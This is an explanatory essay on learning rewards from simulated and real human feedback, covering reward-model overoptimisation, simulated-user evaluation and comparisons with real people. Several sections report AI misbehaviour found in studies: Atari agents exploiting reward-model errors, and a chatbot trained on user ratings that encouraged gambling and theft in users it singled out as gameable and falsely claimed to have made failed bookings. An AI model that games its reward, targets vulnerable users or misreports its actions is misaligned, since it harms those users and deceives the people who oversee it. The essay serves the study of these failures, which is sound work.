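Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor can't see into the hall. She believes each trip through it breaks one vase, so she takes 20 points off any run through the hall, but policy A actually breaks four. A learner that assumes she knows this divides the 20 points by four and infers a penalty of 5 per vase. It then values policy A at 100 − 20 = 80 and policy B at 70, so the robot goes through the hall and the supervisor unknowingly loses 50 points. Filtering out noisy answers would not correct this error, because her preferences were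 consistent and she made no random slips.

A learner given the simulated human's beliefs would divide by one and recover the true penalty of 20, although she has never seen a vase break. If she believed that the hall was empty, she would deduct nothing, and even a learner given that belief could not work out the penalty from her answers. It could at least avoid wrongly inferring that she doesn't mind broken vases, and query her about a run she can see.

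The experimenter can program the simulated human's belief about how many vases are broken, vary it from zero to ten, and measure the regret each time. This shows which mistaken beliefs a method can tolerate, but finding out which of them a real supervisor holds requires asking her.

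## What happens when the learned reward is optimised hard

A learned reward usually contains some errors, even if the simulated human never makes a mistake and the learner knows exactly how that human chooses. The harm these errors do depends on how hard an agent optimises the reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* took the reward model from a successful run in each of nine games, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The models had learned from a simulated human that compared clips by the game's score.

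In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did far worse than the originals. During training, their predicted reward rose sharply while their game score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. An experimenter who couldn't see the game score would have taken the rising predicted reward for success. The published curves come from one run per game, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

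The reward models had looked sound beforehand because, over stretches of 1,000 steps, their predictions mostly rose and fell with the true score. Over stretches of 25 steps the match was looser, and the researchers think the agents exploited this. For example, if the predicted reward starts to rise just before an agent picks up a key, the agent could step back and forth at that spot and collect the reward repeatedly without taking the key.

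### Why optimisation finds the errors

As with the rare vase clips, optimisation favours behaviour that the learned reward overrates, because a high rating can come from real quality or from an error in the behaviour's favour. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure becomes less useful once it is a target.

A simple version of the problem appears in work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Let X be the true reward of some behaviour and let the learned reward be X + Z, where Z is an independent error and both follow normal distributions. Behaviour with a learned reward of x̂ then has an expected true reward of

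E[X | X + Z = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Suppose X and Z both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The fraction at the end is then one half, so half of any apparent gain is error. If a delivery robot generates 100 routes and picks the one with the highest learned reward, that route has an average learned reward of 3.55 and an average true reward of 1.77. With a perfect reward model, the average true reward would have been 2.51.

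These errors hurt the robot's results, but generating more routes always helps it, so they can't explain a falling game score. For the true reward to fall, the errors must get worse as the agent moves away from the data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model learns to reward length, and a policy trained on it keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. They expect this second kind of error to be the main reason true reward eventually falls.

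### A gold model in place of people

Atari games have a built-in score, but chatbot answers don't, and measuring how people's opinion of the answers changes during training would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This model was a network with 6 billion parameters that earlier researchers had trained to predict human preferences.

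A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90 percent of these choices, and the rest was held out for testing. The researchers then optimised the language model's answers against a small reward model and tracked the scores from both that model and the gold model.

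They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either process had moved from the initial policy π₀, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that Hong and colleagues applied to human models:

KL = E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))],

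where E averages over answers y from the optimised policy π and log is the natural logarithm. For best-of-n sampling the divergence has a simple formula,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues used its square root, d = √KL, as their measure of distance. They found that the gold reward R followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

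R is 0 for the initial policy. In the first formula, α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks. The second formula is unreliable very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) with a value of α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means a KL of 4, or a choice among about 147 answers. The table compares this reward model with a second one that has α = 0.9 and β = 0.15.

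| Number of answers, n | Distance, d | Gold reward with model 1 | Gold reward with model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.20 |

With two answers to choose from, model 1 looks slightly better than model 2. With 22,000, it gives little more than half of model 2's gold reward, and with 24 million it has lost everything it gained. A test that optimises only lightly can therefore rank two methods in the wrong order, so it's worth scoring them at several levels of optimisation.

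For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Raising α/β from 2 to 4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20.1, so a modest improvement in a reward model could allow much more optimisation.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the curve for up to 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test. Larger reward models and more data both gave higher peaks in gold reward, although reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The study compared only two sizes of language model. The larger one gained less from the optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

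The distance a policy moves can't be used to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same gain, because some changes to a policy add distance without affecting the reward.

### What later work changed

The 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, and methods have changed since. Direct alignment algorithms, for example, train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's judgements of the answers as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a curve quadratic in KL, but about the same error as a curve quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula. The data therefore support the general shape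 more than the exact equation. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain in true reward is at most

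σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the brackets arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the others. At best, one can pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. With p = 1, the ceiling set by the data is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37 percent. Once KL exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and only adds to the risk of overoptimisation.

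Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, the peak gold reward fitted a straight line in √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while lines in √M and M reached only 0.803 and 0.571. The evidence for slow growth is therefore strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker and was statistically significant only for the two larger reward models. All the experiments reweighted or selected existing answers, so the formula remains untested with full policy training. It is also untested with human judgements.

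*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) presents a more serious challenge to the use of held-out accuracy. Its reward models were language models that compared two short stories and named the better one. Some gave only the verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Both kinds were trained on the choices of a 32-billion-parameter gold model, which was itself trained on votes on Reddit stories. At every size, the models that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold model more often on held-out pairs than those that gave only the verdict.

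The researchers then used the judges to train story-writing policies. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the less accurate, verdict-only judge reached a higher peak score under the gold model. The average gap over all eight was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67 percent of comparisons. Even between two versions of the same reasoning judge, the earlier one, with 79.2 percent accuracy, trained a better policy than the later one, with 82.3 percent.

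Raychev and colleagues can't say that reasoning caused the difference, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. In five of the eight settings, the margin of error around the gap excluded zero, but that margin doesn't include variation between training runs. Still, the result fits the earlier argument that it matters where a reward model's errors are, which you can't tell from a single accuracy figure. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out error hold up equally well under optimisation, but these results suggest that this isn't true across different kinds of reward model.

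Policy size may also matter more than the 2022 results suggested. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps and the next largest after about 320, while the two smallest were still improving near the end of 460 steps. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured distance instead of steps, but someone who trains every policy for the same number of steps could easily train the largest past its peak.

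### Tests of remedies

The most obvious remedy is to stop training early. A common way to do this is to subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance, this penalty raised the learned reward but not the gold reward. It only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, as stopping sooner would have done, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

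Stopping short of the peak also gives up some improvement. In a short experiment, Raychev and colleagues varied how strongly the policy was tied to its starting point, and stronger ties led to less improvement. The best gold rating was below 400 points with the strongest tie and above 1,100 with the weakest. In simulation, the experimenter can locate the peak because they see the gold reward, but a developer who has only the learned reward can't tell which side of the peak a policy is on.

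Another remedy is to collect new answers as the policy changes. In the Atari experiments, lasting exploitation appeared only with frozen reward models. When the simulated human kept comparing clips of the current agent, it marked down any exploit that became common, and the reward model learned from the correction. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for language models from their formula. If the policy covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold reward becomes

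R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. These gains are calculated rather than measured, assuming that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the calculation to fail if the stages become too short.

Ensembles use several reward models, as in the grid experiment by McKinney and colleagues, but averaging their estimates doesn't always protect against one large error. Suppose the delivery robot's usual route is worth 70 points and all five reward models estimate this correctly. An unfamiliar route is worth 60, but the models' estimates are 150, 70, 65, 60 and 55. Their average is 80, so the robot would take the unfamiliar route, as it would if it used only the first model. A cautious rule that uses the lowest estimate, 55, keeps the robot on its usual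 route.

But if none of the five models was trained on examples of broken vases, they may all assign a broken vase a value of 0, and neither rule will help. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles and other cautious estimates among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation. The title of one paper they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues, is more guarded, stating that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", the exploitation of errors in a reward.

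Correcting one known error may not be enough either. Language models often learn that longer answers win comparisons, so researchers sometimes correct for length. In the 2024 work on direct alignment, this correction changed the trade-off between distance and quality but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

### Users who can be manipulated

A gold model gives an answer the same score regardless of the policy's earlier outputs, whereas a person who chats with an AI system may give a better rating because the system flattered or misled them. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down for systems that can actively game their reward, which their own models could not do.

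In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already had safety training, on feedback from other language models playing the users. In one setting, the user asked a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling or drinking. In others, the user wanted to book a trip, was considering something risky, or asked a political question.

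After each conversation, the simulated user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both groups, and repeated the process with new conversations. Another language model judged most of the harmful behaviour.

When every user gave feedback that the chatbot could game, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged gambling and theft. The booking chatbot's tool always failed, but the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, because users couldn't see the error and rated the lie more highly.

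Williams and colleagues then made only some users in the therapy setting "gameable". These users rewarded the chatbot for supporting a harmful wish, and their background notes implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave appropriately with nearly everyone else.

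The chatbot could learn to target gameable users without notes about their gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, faster than it had when the notes described gullibility. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical notes and messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

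A small calculation shows why training can produce this pattern. Suppose encouragement gets a rating of 9 from gameable users and 2 from the rest, while sound advice gets 4 from gameable users and 7 from the rest. Encouragement then has the higher expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2 percent of users are gameable, a chatbot maximising its ratings should give sound advice to any user it knows nothing else about. Now suppose that a certain phrase appears in the messages of 90 percent of gameable users and 1 percent of the others. A user who writes it has a 65 percent chance of being gameable, so encouragement now has the higher expected rating. Training reinforces whatever earned high ratings after such a phrase, so the chatbot can learn to respond this way without doing the calculation.

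### What average scores miss

In this example, the average rating is 6.94 if the chatbot gives everyone sound advice and 6.98 if it encourages everyone who uses the phrase. A developer would see a slight improvement, even though the chatbot now gives harmful encouragement to 2.8 percent of users, including about 1 percent who are not gameable at all. The average rises because a few people rate the harmful encouragement much higher than sound advice, while most people's ratings don't change.

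An average rate of harmful behaviour would be more useful, but it can still look low. If 2 percent of users are gameable, a random sample of 100 users has a 13 percent chance of containing none of them. Standard benchmarks are even less likely to reveal the behaviour, because their prompts may contain none of the clues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots on existing tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The scores often barely changed, even when all the training users had been gameable. When only 2 percent had been, the scores were no different from those before training.

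The researchers could find the problem because they had created the users, knew which ones were gameable, and could report results for each group separately. A developer with real users would first have to guess which groups to compare, and favourite colour is not an obvious way to divide them.

Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but made the chatbot look better on the benchmarks. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead talked users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

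Unlike in the experiments with a gold model, the chatbot here optimised the users' actual ratings, so the fault lay in the ratings, which were a poor guide to what was good for the users, and not in a learned reward. Comparing the chatbot's score with the ratings, however accurately, would never have exposed this fault. That took a separate measure of harm, which again depended on someone having thought of the harm in advance. The simulated users were prompted to reward harmful replies, so the experiment is evidence that a chatbot can learn to find and target such users through training, but it provides little evidence of how many there are.

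### When the gold model is wrong too

The gold model in these experiments is a learned network, and it can make the same errors as the models it is used to evaluate. Suppose the gold model overrates long answers and a smaller model learns this from its labels. A policy trained on the smaller model then writes ever longer answers, and both models' scores rise. The experimenter sees no overoptimisation, even though a human reader would find the answers too long. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated and that their experiments can't capture any gap between the labels and what people want.

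The stories from Raychev and colleagues suggest this is a practical concern. In one setting, 94 percent of the outputs from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line, yet the gold model rated that policy highly. The gold model had learned from stories by people and matched the Reddit votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs, but nobody had checked its judgement on stories by a heavily optimised policy. Like the smaller models, it was scoring stories outside its training data.

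All the models in that study also came from the same family, Qwen3, and the gold model gave verdicts without reasoning, like the judges that did better. It may have favoured policies trained by judges that resembled it. Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies of each kind. It chose the verdict-only side in 42 of them, close to an even split. This second judge was also a Qwen3 model that gave verdicts without reasoning, so even a clear result would have been weak confirmation. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model from a different family than their reward models, which probably reduces the resemblance but can't rule it out, because different families may be trained on similar text.

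The error can also go the other way. If the gold model has an odd preference that people don't share, a small model that fails to learn it will lose gold reward for a mistake no user would mind. The height and position of a peak in gold reward are therefore poor estimates of where real users would become dissatisfied.

A good reply to this objection is that the experiment tests whether a method can recover a known target from the labels that target produces, so it doesn't matter whether the target's preferences are good ones. The gold model provides consistent labels, as many as the researchers like, which are easier to learn from than human feedback. If a policy's gold reward still collapses, the method has failed to recover the target, and the failure is hard to blame on careless labelling.

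The reply works better for showing that a method fails than for choosing between two methods. A comparison is fair only if neither method has a built-in advantage in matching the gold model, and a judge that shares the gold model's family and format may have one. Experimenters can check this by repeating the comparison with gold models from other families, or with a hand-written reward such as a game score, which shares no training data with either method. If one method wins under all of them, its resemblance to the original gold model is probably not the reason.

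## Whether results with simulated humans hold for real people

Real people may answer in ways that no simulated human was programmed to. To find out how much this matters, researchers run the same method once with simulated answers and once with human answers, then compare the resulting agents.

Comparisons between simulated humans and real people are uncommon. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites Muslimani and Taylor's review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than the authors. Authors are poor substitutes for ordinary users because they know how the algorithm works and which answers would help it.

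### Early results from robots and games

Christiano and colleagues paid contractors to compare clips after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. On the simulated robots, the researchers compared a run with 700 human answers to runs with 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from the oracle. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as the oracle's. In the Atari games, 5,500 human answers often led to about the same score as 3,300 from the oracle.

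On some tasks, agents learned better from people's answers than from the oracle's. With Ant, a simulated walking robot, human answers led to significantly better results, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers outscored one trained on the game score. In Qbert, however, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

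This evidence is thin. Each task had only one human run, and on two of the eight robot tasks an author gave the answers because time was short.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* repeated the comparison a year later with agents that had also learned from human demonstrations. Human and simulated answers led to similar scores in most of the nine games. Human answers led to higher scores in Beamrider and clearly lower scores in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Agents learned Montezuma's Revenge from simulated answers but failed to learn it from human ones, partly because people marked down clips in which the character died, which the game score does not penalize, and partly because the learned reward in this game is very sensitive to wrong answers.

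The contractors also caused problems by trying to help. The researchers had told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. The same habit of rewarding partial progress had helped in Enduro. Because its effect varies by game, researchers can't predict results with real people by lowering simulated results by a fixed amount.

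### Three walking tasks with 50 judges per pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made the comparison with far more people in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained a simulated walking robot to stand, walk or run, with ten training runs for each combination of task and source of answers. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of feedback in the first 190,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They could choose a clip, declare a tie or say they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label, and the learner used 100 labelled pairs per round. More than 2,000 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements. The simulated human was an oracle, as in B-Pref.

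The table shows the robots' normalised returns, where 1 matches training on the built-in reward.

| Period | Source of answers | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last feedback round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last feedback round | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last feedback round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last feedback round | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

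At step 190,000, the oracle looked like an excellent stand-in for people. After that, the robots trained on the oracle's answers did better on all three tasks than those trained on people's answers, and far better on standing.

At the start, robots trained on human answers did better than those trained on the oracle's. The robots behaved identically until the first round of feedback, so the crowd and the oracle judged the same clips in that round. After another 20,000 steps of training, the scores with human and oracle answers, respectively, were 0.66 and 0.54 for standing, 0.87 and 0.69 for walking, and 1.01 and 0.96 for running. Metcalf and colleagues think ties explain the difference. The crowd often declared ties, but the oracle never did, because two clips of a flailing robot almost always differ slightly in reward. This fits the B-Pref results, in which a teacher that declared ties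 was sometimes more useful than one that always picked a winner.

The cause of the later gap is less clear. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to guide a robot once its behaviour is close to the goal. For example, they note that the robot trained to walk using human answers actually ran, with both feet off the ground at once. But harder comparisons should have made the judges disagree more, and they disagreed less. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means unanimity, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. On standing, where the final gap was largest, the crowd's answers also matched the oracle's slightly better towards the end.

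Agreement was a poor guide to performance in other ways too. In the first round, the crowd and the oracle gave the same label to only 58 percent of the running pairs, but the robots trained on their labels performed almost equally well. When Metcalf and colleagues trained only on the 100 pairs with the most agreement among the judges, the score for walking was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for pairs picked at random. Perhaps people agree most about obvious cases, from which a learner gains little.

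### The score favours the simulated human

Each of these experiments used the same reward both to generate the simulated answers and to score the agents. Real people's answers could therefore get a low score just because those people wanted something slightly different.

Suppose the delivery robot's real customer subtracts 40 points for a broken vase, while the simulated human subtracts 20, and both give 10 points per parcel. One route delivers 10 parcels and breaks one vase, and another delivers 7 and breaks none. The simulated human values the first route at 80 and the second at 70, while the customer values them at 60 and 70. A robot that has learned the customer's preferences perfectly takes the second route. The experimenter scores it with the simulated human's penalty, records 70 out of a possible 80, and wrongly concludes that the real customer's answers produced a worse robot.

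Some of the gap between 0.61 and 0.96 on standing may have the same cause. If people count a slight crouch as standing but the built-in reward gives it fewer points, a robot trained on their answers will lose points for doing what they asked. Metcalf and colleagues scored the finished robots only by the built-in reward. Showing pairs of the robots to new judges would have helped to separate a difference in standards from a failure to learn. The standards certainly differed in Montezuma's Revenge, since people cared about dying, which the score didn't reflect.

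This scoring puts human answers at a disadvantage, so the cases where they still did better are more convincing. On Ant, in Enduro and in the first round of the walking tasks, people's answers helped the agent earn more of a reward that the people themselves had never seen.

### Does the better method stay better?

Researchers usually run simulated tests to find the best of several methods, so the scores can be wrong as long as they rank the methods correctly. Metcalf and colleagues used only one learning method, so their results don't show whether simulated tests get the ranking right.

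The R4 study compared R4 with RbRL, an older method that also learns from ratings. To simulate human raters, a program rated each clip by the range its true return fell into. Under otherwise identical conditions, R4 either learned faster or ended with a higher return than RbRL on each of the three tasks. Eight people then rated clips of Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, or Hopper, the one-legged robot, or both. The researchers trained separate rewards and agents on each person's ratings. R4 again did better, with average returns of −28 against RbRL's −45 on Reacher and 1,410 against 724 on Hopper. The researchers also tested R4 with simulated ratings on Reacher, and it did only slightly worse with human ones.

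R4 coped with large differences between the participants, who used anywhere from 4 to 12 rating categories and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. The paper's mathematics suggests why. For each clip, R4's loss function is smallest when the predicted rank equals the average rating the clip would get, so careless ratings do no lasting harm if better clips still get higher ratings on average. A shared bias that gave worse clips higher average ratings would still mislead R4.

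The participants probably judged clips more like the simulated rater than most users would. Their instructions described slow movements close to the target as good for Reacher, and repeated hops without a fall as good for Hopper, which is roughly what the built-in rewards measure. They could skip any clip they were unsure about, and seven of the eight had a background in computing or AI. The study is therefore encouraging evidence about two methods that were far apart in simulation, but it doesn't test whether a narrow lead would hold with real people.

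### Four chatbots and 530 people

Tests of chatbots often use another language model to play the human. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether such simulated judgements can approximate human feedback. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far they do by matching each simulated user to a real person.

In 2023, 1,500 people had described themselves, written down how they wanted AI to behave, and rated chatbot replies. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which:

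- an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model trained further on everyone's 2023 ratings
- a version that also learned a short code for each user from that user's ratings
- a Llama model that received a written description of the user in its prompt

Each person talked to all four side by side, on up to four subjects, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. The personalised training scored highest, 5.8 points above the ordinary model. Training on everyone's ratings scored 4.3 points above the ordinary model, and the written description scored 3.6 points below it.

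Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, playing each participant based on their 2023 profile. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's four real conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same subject before ranking the chatbots.

On average, the simulated users ranked the chatbots much as people did. Kirk and colleagues estimated each chatbot's overall strength from the rankings, and the correlation between the human and simulated estimates was 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. However, each correlation is based on only four chatbots. The simulated users who read the real conversations also put the two best chatbots in the wrong order, although people's rankings didn't clearly separate those two.

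To measure how well a simulated user matched their real counterpart, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Four chatbots form six pairs. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / 6.

Suppose a person ranks the chatbots W, X, Y, Z and the simulated user ranks them W, Y, X, Z. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and differ only on X and Y, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random ones average 0.

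People aren't perfectly consistent either, so 1 is too high a standard. Kirk and colleagues turned each person's 0–100 ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking that person had given directly.

| Compared with the person's own ranking | Average Kendall's tau | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 69% |
| Simulated user who read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
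| Simulated user who held their own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.22 means that the two rankings agree on 61 percent of pairs, and a tau of 0.11 means that they agree on about 56 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the simulated users who held their own conversations. The person's ratings and ranking covered the same four conversations, whereas someone who started four new ones might well have picked a different favourite. But giving the simulated user the person's real opening message made little difference. Outdated profiles probably don't explain the result either, since 92 percent of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 still described their preferences.

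### Why averages survive when individuals are lost

A simulated user can match the average preference without any information about the individual. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y. A program that picks X 60 percent of the time, regardless of whom it simulates, will reproduce that average, but it will agree with a randomly chosen person only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time.

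GPT-4o's results look somewhat like this, because many of its general preferences matched people's. Real and simulated users favoured longer, more specific and more flattering replies to a similar extent. Some of these preferences are superficial. The opening replies averaged 355 characters for the two chatbots trained on ratings, 306 for the ordinary model and 262 for the one with a written description, so a program that only counted characters would have recovered most of the human ranking. The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are therefore less impressive, as they may partly reflect a shared preference for long answers. The personalised chatbot still had an advantage with people after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length.

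Position bias distorts individual rankings in the same way. Each chatbot had an equal chance of appearing in each of the four positions, so unbiased users would rank each position best 25 percent of the time. People were close to this, with shares between 23 and 29 percent. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the chatbot in the first position best 45 percent of the time and the one in the last position best 7 percent of the time. Because the order was random, every chatbot benefited about equally, and the bias largely cancelled out in the averages. But if a researcher always listed their own method first, it would look clearly better than three equally good chatbots.

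A real person's true preference is also harder to determine than a simulated person's. People's ratings and the amounts they said they would pay for each chatbot indicated the same favourite in 72 percent of cases. Their behaviour, such as which chatbot they wrote to first, matched their stated preferences in only about 30 to 39 percent of cases. A simulated human has one ground-truth reward, so a method tested on one never has to deal with this conflict.

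### Simulated users change the conversation

A simulated user that talks to the system under test can change the behaviour it is supposed to judge. When GPT-4o played the user, it wrote long, polished messages and often agreed with the chatbot, whereas real users tended to write short, informal messages. Another language model rated both groups on a scale from 1 to 10. For flattery, it gave simulated users 3.4 and real users 1.2. For natural writing, it gave simulated users 2.3 and real users 7.3. Simulated users favoured general topics such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real users brought up some politically sensitive subjects and recent news.

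In response, the chatbots were more flattering, more specific and more opinionated with simulated users than with real ones. When a real user became more flattering, the chatbot tended to flatter more in its next reply, whereas with simulated users it tended to flatter less. A researcher who used these simulated users to test whether users and chatbots escalate each other's flattery would therefore have missed the problem. The manipulation that Williams and colleagues observed with simulated users could likewise develop at a different speed, or take a different form, with real ones.

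GPT-4o with a written profile is a simple simulator, and Kirk and colleagues point out that newer ones are trained further to imitate people more closely. Their results therefore describe a common practice, not the limit of what simulation can achieve.

### When errors cancel out

A simulated human who rates everything two points too high still identifies the better of two methods, so comparisons are safer than absolute scores if the error affects both sides equally. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how often errors are equal in this way in opinion surveys. Six language models answered 60 survey questions as randomly chosen people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real survey results.

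About 58 percent of the variation in the errors was common to all six models. Of that shared part, 65 percent was the same in every country, so it disappeared when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's result from another's. This reduced the average error only slightly, from 19.9 percentage points for a single country's result to 16.6 points for a difference between two countries. Among the differences for which the data could show whether the error exceeded ten points, 64 percent were wrong by more than that.

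Zerhoudi also tested whether researchers could use disagreement among the models to detect bad estimates. When one estimate was valid and the other invalid, the models disagreed more about the invalid one 87 percent of the time for differences between countries, but only 71 percent of the time for single results. As with ensembles of reward models, disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

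Simulated users were very good at comparing chatbots but very bad at comparing countries, probably because the two tasks require different knowledge. Ranking chatbots only requires knowing what people in general like, whereas comparing Poland with Kenya requires knowing how one group of people differs from another. The country comparison is closer to the task of matching individuals, which GPT-4o did badly.

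Comparing methods doesn't always cancel out the simulated human's errors, either. The delivery robot's policies A (10 parcels, 4 broken vases) and B (7 parcels, none) are worth 20 and 70 points to a customer who subtracts 20 points for each broken vase. A simulated human who subtracts only 10 values them at 60 and 70, so the order is still right but the gap shrinks from 50 points to 10. If the simulated human subtracts only 5, the values are 80 and 70, and the worse policy ranks first. The error can't cancel out because it affects only the policy that breaks vases.

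Zerhoudi similarly warns that researchers studying interactive systems have to test whether the bias is the same for every system before they assume it is. There are already signs that it isn't. In conversational search, a simulated user overstated how well the system worked at the points where real users found little. Zhou and colleagues, cited by both Zerhoudi and Kirk and colleagues, found that simulated users were more cooperative than real ones and inflated the success rates of AI agents. Systems that depend heavily on a cooperative user would presumably gain the most.

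A modest amount of human data can correct some of the error. For each question, Zerhoudi calculated the models' average error in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five, which reduced the average error in those five from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Corrections taken from unrelated questions made the estimates worse, so the improvement came from information about each question. Developers of preference-learning methods could do the same by testing a few methods with both people and simulated humans and using the difference to adjust later simulated scores. The adjustment would be reliable only for new methods that lead to the same errors in the simulated humans' responses as the old ones.

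### Which results to trust

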